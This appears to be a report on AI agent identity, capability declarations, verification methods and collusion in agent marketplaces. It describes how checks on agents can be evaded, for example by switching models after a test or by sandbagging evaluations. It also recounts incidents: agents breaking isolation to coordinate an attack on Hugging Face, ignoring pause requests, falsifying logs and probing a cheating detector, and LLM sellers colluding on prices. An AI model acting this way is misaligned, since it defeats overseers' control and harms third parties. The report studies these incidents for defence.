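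Skills are harder to test because the protocol gives them no fixed meaning. Other agents read them when deciding where to send work, and Ghumare compares the sample requests to "product copy". By design, agents don't see each other's tools, memory, models or plans, so companies can work together without revealing how their agents operate.

Operators have an incentive to exaggerate what their agents can do. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could take over task allocation by misusing its card, without breaking any identity check. Buyers have reason to worry about exaggeration, but omissions are a bigger risk for a marketplace that is looking for collusion. They are harder to notice because nobody tries to use an ability that isn't on the card.

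AgentFacts allows outsiders to vouch for claims. Companies, industry groups or certification bodies could sign claims in their own fields and recognise each other's signatures. A cautious client could insist on two independent audits. But the format also allows self-certification, as in the Salesforce example.

AgentDID, a system that combines decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials, has a credential for test results. In Xu and colleagues' example, an agent scores 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents. This is the average of its scores for planning (0.82), using tools in a simulated shop (0.75), operating a computer (0.68) and lateral thinking (0.89). The credential also links to the full report and includes a hash of the test data. A reader can therefore find out what the score means, which isn't possible with the 4.8 in the Salesforce record.

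As with signed agent cards, the signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't prove it true. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their checks properly, and each client keeps its own list of trusted issuers. A marketplace may find it easier to judge a few testers than thousands of shops. However, the agent itself applies for the credential, so its operator could look for a lenient tester among those the marketplace accepts.

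### How well published descriptions match the software

The best evidence on how accurate declarations are is about tools, not whole agents. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server gives the model a written description of each tool. The model picks tools from these descriptions without seeing the code, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that providers can write them however they like.

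Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers with the tools' code. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools (about 1,900). Most of these were on a small share of the servers. A language model made the comparisons, so the figure depends on its judgement. To reduce bias, the researchers asked the model separately whether each description matched the code and whether it conflicted with the code, and used a further step to settle disagreements.

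In most of the mismatches, the description misstated what the tool does, particularly by overclaiming. For example, a description might say that a tool searches local and cloud files when the code searches only local ones. Some tools also had side effects that their descriptions left out. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. In the grinder market, a hidden side effect like that could be a bigger problem than an overclaim. If Alder and Birch used the same price-analysis tool, and it sent their queries to its owner, the owner would know both shops' plans.

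Shi and colleagues point out that mismatches can be accidental, since developers often change the code and forget to update the description. Some published tools don't work at all. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers chosen at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. In a hand-picked sample, 66.7% completed the exchange, so surveys of popular servers are likely to make the registry look better than it is. Of the random servers' tools, 58.8% lacked optional safety annotations.

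The tools in these studies were public, so anyone could install them or read their code. A marketplace would not have that access to Alder's agent, because operators usually keep an agent's model settings and instructions private. Outsiders therefore have to rely on tests, cryptographic evidence or hardware.

### Challenge tasks

One way to check an agent is to set it a small task just before dealing with it. In Xu and colleagues' design, the checking agent sends a new piece of text and a list of tools. The other agent must summarise the text, look up today's date and compute the text's hash before a deadline. The checker compares that hash with one it computes itself, then uses a language model to confirm that the rest of the answer agrees with the tools' results. A correct answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and has working tools, and the response time gives a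 rough idea of how busy it is.

The whole procedure, including the identity check, took about 13.5 seconds, and stayed the same as the number of pairs running it at once rose from one to 50. Registering an agent's identifier on a public blockchain would cost an estimated $0.88.

Xu and colleagues measured speed and cost, but not how often an agent passes when it should fail. Their security proof largely avoids this problem by defining readiness as the behaviour the checker can observe. An agent that forwards the task to a more capable agent would therefore count as ready. This may not matter to a customer who only wants a summary, but a marketplace checking what Alder's own agent can do would get the wrong answer. An agent could also hide its abilities just by answering badly.

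### Evaluation by a third party

An independent tester can spend longer and set more varied tasks. Before signing an AgentDID credential, the issuer sends test queries to each declared tool, runs standard benchmarks suited to the agent's declared field, and records the scores. This makes sense for someone choosing a translator, but it leaves undeclared abilities untested. A tester would have no reason to check whether Alder's pricing agent can hide messages in product listings, because Alder doesn't declare that ability.

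Scores also need a margin of error. If 0.785 were the success rate on 200 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.84, so a rule that admitted only agents scoring below 0.8 would often misclassify those near the cutoff.

An agent can pass all its tests even when they cover only part of what it is supposed to do. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (2026) examines how well tests cover the specified behaviour of Alibaba Cloud's skills, which are packages that equip an agent for a particular job. In 57 of 157 initial assessments (36%), coverage fell below the company's 80% minimum.

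Testing the skill package without the agent isn't enough either. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), agents didn't always use an available skill, and they sometimes skipped steps even when the researchers required them to use the skill. A credential for the package would then describe a procedure that the agent doesn't reliably follow.

### Hashing the tool set

Cryptography can show whether an agent's list of tools has changed, though it can't measure the agent's ability. Zhou's system records each tool's name, version, permissions and hash, then hashes the whole list and puts the result in the agent's certificate. When the agent requests access, the software hashes the current list and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. If an agent certified to write and test code acquired a web browser, it would lose access until a person or organisation authorised the change.

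This check is fast. Hashing a list of 100 tools took about 52 microseconds, and verifying the certificates took about 97. The system detected both changes that Zhou made to an agent's tools in a live test, and it raised no false alarms in 630 ordinary tool calls. Companies may not want to show the other party their full list of tools, so Zhou also tested a version in which the agent proves selected facts about its certificate and keeps the rest hidden. Verifying that proof took about 14 milliseconds.

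For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the provider could replace the code without changing the hash. Zhou also assumes that attackers may compromise agents but not the organisations behind them. That is reasonable when a company wants to protect itself from its own agents, but in a collusion case the company may be the suspect. Alder could keep presenting the old list while its agent used a longer one, unless the agent's tool calls went through a gateway that someone else controlled.

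### Testing for a substituted model

Operators may also declare one model and run another, perhaps because the other is cheaper or untested. Fane's format has a field for the type of agent, with values such as "claude" and "gpt", but forbids using it in security decisions because nobody verifies it.

Zhou proposes re-running the agent's outputs. An auditor takes a recorded input, gives it to the declared model with the same settings, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. Suppose a substituted model would fail this comparison on a share p of all prompts. It would then pass n randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 1% gives the largest share that n successful checks can't rule out with 99% confidence:

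p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 50 checks, p is about 9%, falling to 2.3% for 200 and 0.9% for 500. If Alder's agent set 1,000 prices a month, it could pass 50 checks even if up to about 90 of those prices came from prompts on which the models differ. The formula also assumes that the checks resemble ordinary use. If a model behaved differently only when Birch's price ended in a 7, an audit might never include such a price.

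Honest agents also fail these checks, which is a more serious difficulty. Zhou compared outputs from nine models by seven providers, using the setting that makes a model's answers least random. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the character match averaged 0.54 for two answers from the same model and 0.11 for answers from different models. The same-model average was 0.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Kimi K2.5.

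The best single measure was the overlap between the words in two answers. At its best threshold, its false-alarm and miss rates added up to about 41% (Youden's J, which is 1 minus this sum, was 0.592). That is much too high for a rule that requires an agent to pass every check. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, an honest agent would pass 50 checks in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

An auditor could count failures instead. Suppose an honest agent fails 20% of checks and a substitute fails 79%, which is consistent with Zhou's combined error rate. Out of 50 checks, the honest agent would fail about 10 and the substitute about 40. If the checks were independent, a cut-off of 25 would almost always tell them apart. But counting wouldn't reveal an occasional swap. If Alder used the other model for 5% of its requests, expected failures would rise only from 10 to 11.5, well within normal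 variation. Counting would also work poorly for a model like Kimi K2.5, whose repeated answers are barely more alike than answers from different models.

Zhou also trained hidden behaviour into three small open models, and the checks detected the altered models at least 90% of the time in every configuration. These were probably easy cases, because the altered models' answers had an average match of just 0.06 with the originals, lower than the figure for different commercial models. Zhou leaves open how well the method would detect a more carefully disguised change.

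Comparing two texts takes almost no time, but re-running the model takes about as much computation as the original work. The auditor also needs the recorded input and access to the same version of the model. In a chain of agents, the check can confirm only that each one processed its input faithfully. If Cedar, the wholesaler, bases a quote on figures from an agent that nobody can verify, re-running Cedar's agent won't show whether the figures were genuine.

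AgentDID uses a watermark to check that an agent runs the model it declares. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text and that anyone can detect with a public key. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks for the pattern in its answer. This works only if the developer watermarks its models, and an agent could still get its test answer from the declared model and switch to another afterwards.

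### Attestation by secure hardware

A secure processor can provide more direct evidence of which software is running. It hashes a program while loading it into protected memory. When a counterparty asks for evidence, the processor signs that hash and a fresh random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The counterparty verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If Alder had loaded a different model, and the hash covered the model's weights, the two hashes would not match.

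Zhou prefers attestation to re-running outputs because the result doesn't depend on a sample. But most commercial model services don't yet offer attestation, and the counterparty has to trust the hardware manufacturer and its supply chain. Researchers have broken such protections before, as in 2018, when the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that Intel's SGX processors used to sign attestations. The risk is greater if Alder runs the model on its own machines, because a company with a motive to collude then has physical access to the hardware.

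Attestation also covers only the software that the processor measures. An agent can connect to a new tool after the measurement and still present a valid attestation. A matching hash is useful only if someone has tested the software it belongs to. The sellers that reached high prices in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments ran the model they were supposed to run, so their hashes would have matched.

Some systems replace the trusted processor with a mathematical proof that the declared model produced the output. Zhou puts the time for one such system, BAID, at about 120 seconds per interaction. That delay might be acceptable for a large contract, but not for a shop that changes its prices every few minutes.

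### Why failed tests can't rule out an ability

All these methods are better at confirming an ability than at ruling one out. If Alder's agent hides a message in a product listing and another agent reads it, Alder's agent has that ability, unless it had outside help or was lucky. If the test fails, the agent may still have the ability and might have succeeded on another attempt.

Suppose an agent fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. With a 3% success rate, an agent that tried once an hour would succeed after about 33 hours on average. A thousand failures would lower the upper limit to 0.3%, but no number of failures would bring it to zero.

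The limits found by a capability test apply only under the conditions of that test. The same model might succeed with a better prompt, an extra tool, more time or a second agent that contributes a missing step. An agent may also hold back when it knows it is being evaluated, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the agent was unable to do the task or chose not to.

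Reading the software doesn't solve this problem. Zhou appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's output will always be safe. The theorem applies to agents that can run any code. A narrower agent may be easier to analyse, but its model still has abilities that nobody has listed.

For this reason, a marketplace would do better to enforce limits on agents' permissions than to rely on declarations that they lack an ability. It could block messages between Alder's and Birch's agents without knowing whether either can negotiate a cartel, or remove the code tool without knowing what programs the agent might write. However, a pricing agent has to see the market and set a price, and those two permissions are enough for tacit collusion.

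### How declarations go out of date

Suppose the marketplace holds an accurate declaration for Alder's agent dated 1 March. On 3 April, the provider of the agent's model updates the model without changing its name. On 10 April, Alder replaces the instruction to maximise this week's profit with one to protect profits over the long term. On 12 April, Alder adds a tool that reports Birch's past prices. The declaration's signature still verifies, but the earlier tests were run on an agent with an older version of the model, a different instruction and no such tool.

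Each of the three checks on the agent's software would miss some of these changes:

| Change | Hash of the tool set | Re-running outputs | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model with the same name | Missed | Detected only if the auditor still has the old version | Detected if the processor measures the model |
| New instructions | Missed | Missed, because the auditor re-runs the new instructions too | Detected only if the processor measures the instructions |
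| New tool | Detected if the software reports the current list | Not a reliable test | Missed if the agent connects to the tool after loading |

The formats leave much of the updating to operators. Li and colleagues make each agent responsible for keeping its description consistent with its current state, but under their draft an agent only "MAY" send an update after a change. Fane relies more on monitoring. The identity provider looks for agents that use undeclared permissions or connect to undeclared servers, then lowers their trust score by 5% for the first violation and 10% for a repeat. Monitoring can detect a new tool only after the agent has used it, and only if the provider can see the connection.

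Expiry dates limit how long an old claim can circulate. In AgentFacts, the network addresses may expire after minutes or hours, but the certificate in the Salesforce example lasts a year. An issuer can also renew a certificate without repeating the tests.

Zhou's stricter rule requires a new certificate whenever a tool changes. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, which take very little computation. A certificate can reduce this number by covering a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool, but the agent can then receive updates within that range without further approval. Retesting the agent after every change would take far more work than signing a new certificate, so operators will be tempted to renew the signature and keep the old test scores.

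The new instructions could do the most harm in the grinder market. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, pairs of sellers colluded when they were patient but not when they cared only about immediate profit. Alder could switch between these two goals by editing one sentence of its instructions, without changing its model, tools or agent card.

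## Group behaviour that individual declarations do not predict

Even if every agent's declaration were complete, true and up to date, a marketplace would still need to know what the agents can do together. It could work out part of this from the declarations by simple logic, but the rest depends on how the agents respond to one another, which a list of individual capabilities doesn't cover.

### Two harmless agents and a leak

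Cedar, the wholesaler, might run two agents. The first is allowed to read customer records and write to a shared folder. The second is allowed to read the folder and send email to outside addresses. Neither can leak the records on its own, because the first can't contact anyone outside Cedar and the second can't open the records. But if the first copies a record into the folder, the second can email it to someone outside Cedar.

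Merging the two lists gives only four separate permissions, and leaking records isn't one of them. The leak becomes visible when we treat each permission as a step that data can take, and join the steps:

records → first agent → folder → second agent → outside address

Together, the two agents' permissions allow data to take every route that either agent's permissions allow alone, plus any route that needs steps from both. The route from the records to an outside address is one of these extra routes.

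The leak could happen without intent, for example if the first agent included a customer's details in a routine summary. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, even with explicit privacy instructions. An agent may also use its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them, a failure known as the confused deputy. Language models are prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whoever gives them instructions.

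Checking permissions at every step wouldn't prevent the leak, because Cedar permits every step. A better defence would be to label the data with its origin, keep the label on every copy, and have the email system refuse to send anything that came from the customer records.

### Why testing every group is impractical

A program can find routes like Cedar's by starting at the records and following each permitted step. But when the outcome depends on how models interpret one another's messages, someone has to run the agents together to see what happens.

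With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. This is 1,013 groups for 10 agents, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Testing only the 190 pairs among 20 agents would miss any behaviour that requires three or more agents. Each group also needs repeated runs, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

Even a group's accuracy can't be predicted from the accuracy of its members alone. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and take a majority vote. The group is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they always make the same errors. Language models' errors are often not independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

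Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system in the configuration its operator plans to use, starting with a few agents in a closed environment. They acknowledge that such simplified tests differ widely from real deployments. The difference would be especially large in a marketplace, where the mix of agents may change every day.

### Shared conventions and collective bias

Agents can settle on common habits that nobody chose for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group or offer a reward for group-wide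 agreement.

The whole group settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

The groups favoured certain letters even when the individual agents appeared not to. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, it picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By an agent's third interaction, it picked M 56.3% of the time, and groups tended to settle on M.

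The cause was an uneven response to certain histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. So the model had a bias of its own, but the bias appeared only after a history of playing with others. A tester could in principle find it by giving a single agent invented histories. With a memory of five interactions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories for two letters and ten billion for ten letters.

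The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share of added agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to one agent. A declaration that an agent always answers "Q" would look harmless and wouldn't help anyone predict whether that agent could convert 47 others.

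These models date from 2023 and 2024, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The game also rewarded agents directly for matching each other. Sellers can gain by undercutting competitors, so the experiment doesn't show that they would settle on a common price as easily.

Mixing models doesn't necessarily make a group more predictable. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. Nobody could have predicted this just from knowing that each agent could create files and search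 a mailbox.

### Roles in a guessing game

Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) examined whether agents divide up work without discussing it. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would keep swinging past the target, so they needed to behave differently from one another.

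Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

When agents had only the rules, the differences between them were noise and temporary drift. Stable roles, such as consistently guessing low, appeared only among agents with personas, and the extra instruction made them more pronounced. Riedl hadn't told any persona to guess high or low, but had introduced the differences that the roles grew out of. The roles brought no clear benefit, since success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

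The study includes a mathematical test of whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before calling a group's behaviour emergent. The test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits that knowing X provides about Y. If V is the group's total error and X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' guesses, the score is:

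S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the guesses do. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the next result depends only on whether their choices match. Either choice alone provides no information about the result, but knowing whether they match provides one bit, so S = 1.

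Across all runs, the evidence for a positive score was strong in every condition. But only about 3.5% of individual runs were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The test may help researchers compare types of groups, but a marketplace couldn't use this version to determine whether one particular group had begun to coordinate.

### The July 2026 incident

A far larger group formed inside OpenAI in July 2026. To measure its models' hacking skills, the company launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)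 counts more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

The agents organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents it chose recruited others for risky experiments. The agents also introduced signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

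METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results, whereas an agent working alone would have had nobody to pass them to.

About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model, so descriptions of the individual agents could hardly have predicted which of them would do what. Their circumstances mattered more. The main coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the message board, but a larger computing budget. Task difficulty mattered too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

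The models' behaviour during training gave some warning. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common, possibly because the models were generalising from other exercises in which they were allowed to collaborate. Declaring that tendency would have been more useful than listing skills, but OpenAI measured it only after the incident.

The agents did not always work well together. Some ignored requests to pause, and others got in each other's way. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model may have overstated how well they coordinated. The attack also served no purpose, because the agents' main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would detect their cheating, and OpenAI's scorer didn't check for the kind of cheating they were trying to hide.

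### Preventing the attack and tracing it

OpenAI ran all the agents, so it would have learned nothing new from proof of ownership. Identities wouldn't have stopped the agents from finding each other or attacking another company. Capability declarations probably wouldn't have either, since OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack.

Acting on earlier warnings might have done more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the board. OpenAI's planned remedies include stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, which restrict or observe what agents do regardless of who owns them.

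Identities could have done more to speed up tracing the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether the breach had affected its data. An alert about unusual credential use on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

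If the agents' requests had carried a verifiable OpenAI identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack. But the agents used other people's credentials and worked partly from a computing environment belonging to another company's customer, so their requests might have carried no identifier, or one that pointed to the wrong organisation. An identifier would have been much more useful if Hugging Face had refused requests without one.

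Saved transcripts made most of the tracing inside OpenAI possible. METR checked a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts weren't fully reliable because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them, though the falsifications METR found were only small tests. The agents had also chosen their own names, and METR at first mistook the main coordinator's name for a phase of a project. An identifier assigned by OpenAI on every message would have prevented that confusion. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, the investigators would also have needed access to 50 sets of logs.

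### Mapping interactions between agents

Each declaration describes a single agent, but stable identifiers let analysts study the connections between agents. They can build an interaction graph in which each agent is a node and each message, assignment or payment is a link. The identifiers let them attribute links to the right agents, and they can add each agent's declared permissions to its node.

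The analyst finds influential agents by counting the assignments each one sends and tracing them as recipients pass work on. METR did something similar for the July incident. The main coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, but 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even so, counting only direct assignments would probably have understated the coordinator's influence.

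A program can also search the same graph for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as Cedar's. The work grows roughly with the number of links, so the program doesn't have to examine 2ⁿ groups. However, it finds only the kinds of path someone has thought to search for. In a well-connected company, almost every agent might have some route to outside email, and the analyst would then need to know which data had actually moved.

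Some forms of influence wouldn't show up in a record of which agents contact each other. Ashery and colleagues paired their agents at random, so the one that converted 47 others would have had about as many links as any other agent. Riedl's agents sent each other no messages. Tacit collusion doesn't require messages either, so detecting it would mean screening prices.

A graph also includes only the channels that someone records. Even a crude graph could have exposed the July group early, because isolated agents should have had no links, and 53 of them posted nearly 1,200 messages in the board's first three hours. But the agents were using a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software, so monitoring only the approved messaging tools would have missed them. An ordinary marketplace has the opposite problem, because thousands of agents exchange legitimate messages and the busiest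 node may just be a courier taking bookings.

A company can build a graph of its own agents if it keeps the right logs. A marketplace can map the messages that pass through its systems, but it can map those that Alder and Birch exchange elsewhere only if its terms require sellers to share their monitoring data. A model provider might see agents from many companies, but only those that use its models, and it would learn a lot about its customers' business. On an open network, nobody is likely to see the whole graph.

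Reid and colleagues include an interaction graph among their suggested controls for a single company's agents but don't report a test of how well it works. METR's investigation is evidence that analysts can identify coordinators afterwards if they have nearly complete records. The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in computing credits. During the attack, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day, so a live monitoring system would have had only hours to find the coordinators.

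## How identity could deter or expose collusion

For collusion to lead to a penalty, someone has to notice a suspicious pattern, such as two shops whose prices keep rising together. An investigator then has to trace the prices or messages to particular agents, and those agents to their owners. Finally, a marketplace, regulator or court has to impose the penalty. Identity checks help with this tracing, but they make no difference if nobody notices the pattern or if the agents haven't broken any rule.

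### The deterrence condition

Patient sellers can profit from collusion because each fears a price war if it undercuts the other. To deter them, an outside penalty has to outweigh that profit. Suppose colluding earns a shop an extra G. The chance that someone detects the collusion is p, investigators trace a share r of detected cases to someone who can pay, and the penalty is F. On average, the shop loses by colluding if:

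p × r × F > G

In the grinder market, Alder earns 50 a round by colluding with Birch and nothing in a price war, so G = 50. If the marketplace detects 5% of collusive rounds and traces all of those it detects (r = 1), F must exceed 1,000. If it traces only one in five (r = 0.2), F must exceed 5,000. Raising r from 0.2 to 1 therefore deters as much as detecting five times as many collusive rounds.

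The gain from collusion and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. Alder gains 5,000 over 100 rounds. If the marketplace has only a 5% chance of ever detecting the collusion, the penalty must exceed 100,000 to deter it, even with perfect tracing.

An offender also can't pay more than it owns. If Birch Ltd has assets of 800, its expected loss is at most 0.05 × 800 = 40, however large the fine, which is less than the gain of 50. An identity check that traces an agent to a company with no assets doesn't raise r.

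*Institutional AI* uses a similar condition with no term for tracing, because its experimenters always knew which firm had made each decision. The grinder marketplace has contracts with both shops, so it is in nearly the same position. Better credentials would raise the tracing term r very little, and the marketplace would gain more from better detection. Identity checks could help more where agents come and go without a contract.

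### Price and bid screens

Regulators use screens to look for collusion. Screens are statistical tests for patterns more common among colluders than among competitors. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews their use in human markets. Electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for generators that withhold capacity at the same time. In public procurement, researchers have trained programs on past cartel cases to recognise suspicious bids, and programs trained in one country have worked in others.

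*Institutional AI* applied four simple signals to AI sellers that chose how much to produce. A program flagged sellers that changed their output in the same direction at the same time or whose outputs stayed unusually similar for several rounds. It also flagged any product that one seller dominated and any seller that concentrated on one product.

A marketplace can measure how similar prices are by dividing their standard deviation by their average. If five shops charge $78, $82, $85, $90 and $95 for the same grinder, the ratio is 0.07. If they later charge $89, $90, $90, $90 and $91, it falls to 0.007. The shops may have started to collude, but they may also have received the same new price list from Cedar, the wholesaler, or started renting the same pricing model.

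These innocent explanations matter because most sellers probably don't collude. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of sellers are colluding, and a screen flags 80% of those pairs and 5% of the others. It would flag 16 colluding pairs and 49 innocent ones. Because about three-quarters of the flagged pairs would be innocent, a flag can justify an audit but not a fine.

### Why screens need ownership records

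Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares. Five independent shops with 20% each give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one company owns three of them, the correct figure is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. A marketplace operator who didn't know about the shared owner would count five competitors and still get 0.2.

Matching prices among those three shops wouldn't be evidence of an agreement between rivals. In a tender, though, hidden common ownership could itself deceive the buyer, who thinks it is comparing rival bids.

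If three suppliers were equally likely to win each of 12 contracts, they would win in strict rotation by chance only about once in 89,000 attempts. An investigator who saw this pattern would still have to check whether the suppliers were independent and whether each one bid high because it was busy with its last contract.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that markets look for price-fixing among "supposedly independent agents" and for circular transactions. A payment that passes from one shop to another and back may look like ordinary trade until ownership records show that one person controls both. The records have to be accurate, since one party might register under many names.

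### Entry conditions, deposits and bans

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would make legal identity a condition of entering a market for agents. Each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The same requirement would apply to any agent it helped create.

Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would also place a deposit in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. The market could also revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its transaction history for investigation.

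A deposit makes tracing less important, because the market already holds the money and can keep it without finding the owner. But with a 5% chance of detection, the deposit would need to exceed 1,000 for every 50 of gain, and small sellers might not be able to tie up that much. Legal identity would still help the market collect penalties larger than the deposit and stop a banned owner from returning under another name.

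The test of malice or negligence fits some kinds of collusion poorly. For example, two pricing agents told to maximise profit may drift to a high price without malice or negligence. Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as a research agenda and don't test it. They warn that anyone who captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

Idowu and colleagues look for AI-agent equivalents of the methods already used against cartels. A platform could lower an agent's score, take away its tools, restrict it to low-value deals or ban it. It could also copy leniency programmes, in which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel for which the European Commission fined other manufacturers €2.93 billion.

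Confession is attractive only if offenders can't escape the penalty for staying silent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose "Model A" was banned could make a 1% change and deploy it as "Model A.1". Banning the owner would prevent this, but it would also exclude any of the owner's agents that had done nothing wrong.

Some procurement authorities also require bidders to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, which makes prosecution easier if the statement is false. A marketplace could ask Alder's owner for a similar certificate, which might be more useful than a list of the pricing agent's skills. However, a seller that colluded tacitly could sign it truthfully.

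### Written rules and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* tested whether agents obey a rule against collusion when nobody enforces it. Two agents each ran a firm in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to make and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make two products, and the firms could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each had a near-monopoly on one. The researchers ran 90 markets under each condition, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

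| Condition | Markets with severe collusion | Markets with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Rule in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Rule with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

To enforce the rule, a program checked the firms' output for the four signals described above. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. The agents also received notices explaining their status and how to recover it.

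The unenforced rule made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. But in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, a similar instruction brought the same model's prices almost down to cost. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude on prices even when told not to. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on both the model and the market, so a marketplace shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

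The enforcement was far more intensive than any regulator's. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets and issued 427 fines, nearly five per market. Every fine reached the right firm, so r was 1. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to frequent and certain penalties, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a 5% chance of a large fine.

The program also checked for the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents might have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Total profits were 16% lower than in the markets without the rule, but some of that drop may have come from the fines.

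### Deposits and anonymous informers

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines deposits with rewards for informers. In its simulation, ten agents paid deposits and then chose tasks worth 100 each. An agent that reported its fellow colluders received their deposits. In a group of three with deposits of 1,000 each, the informer would gain 2,000.

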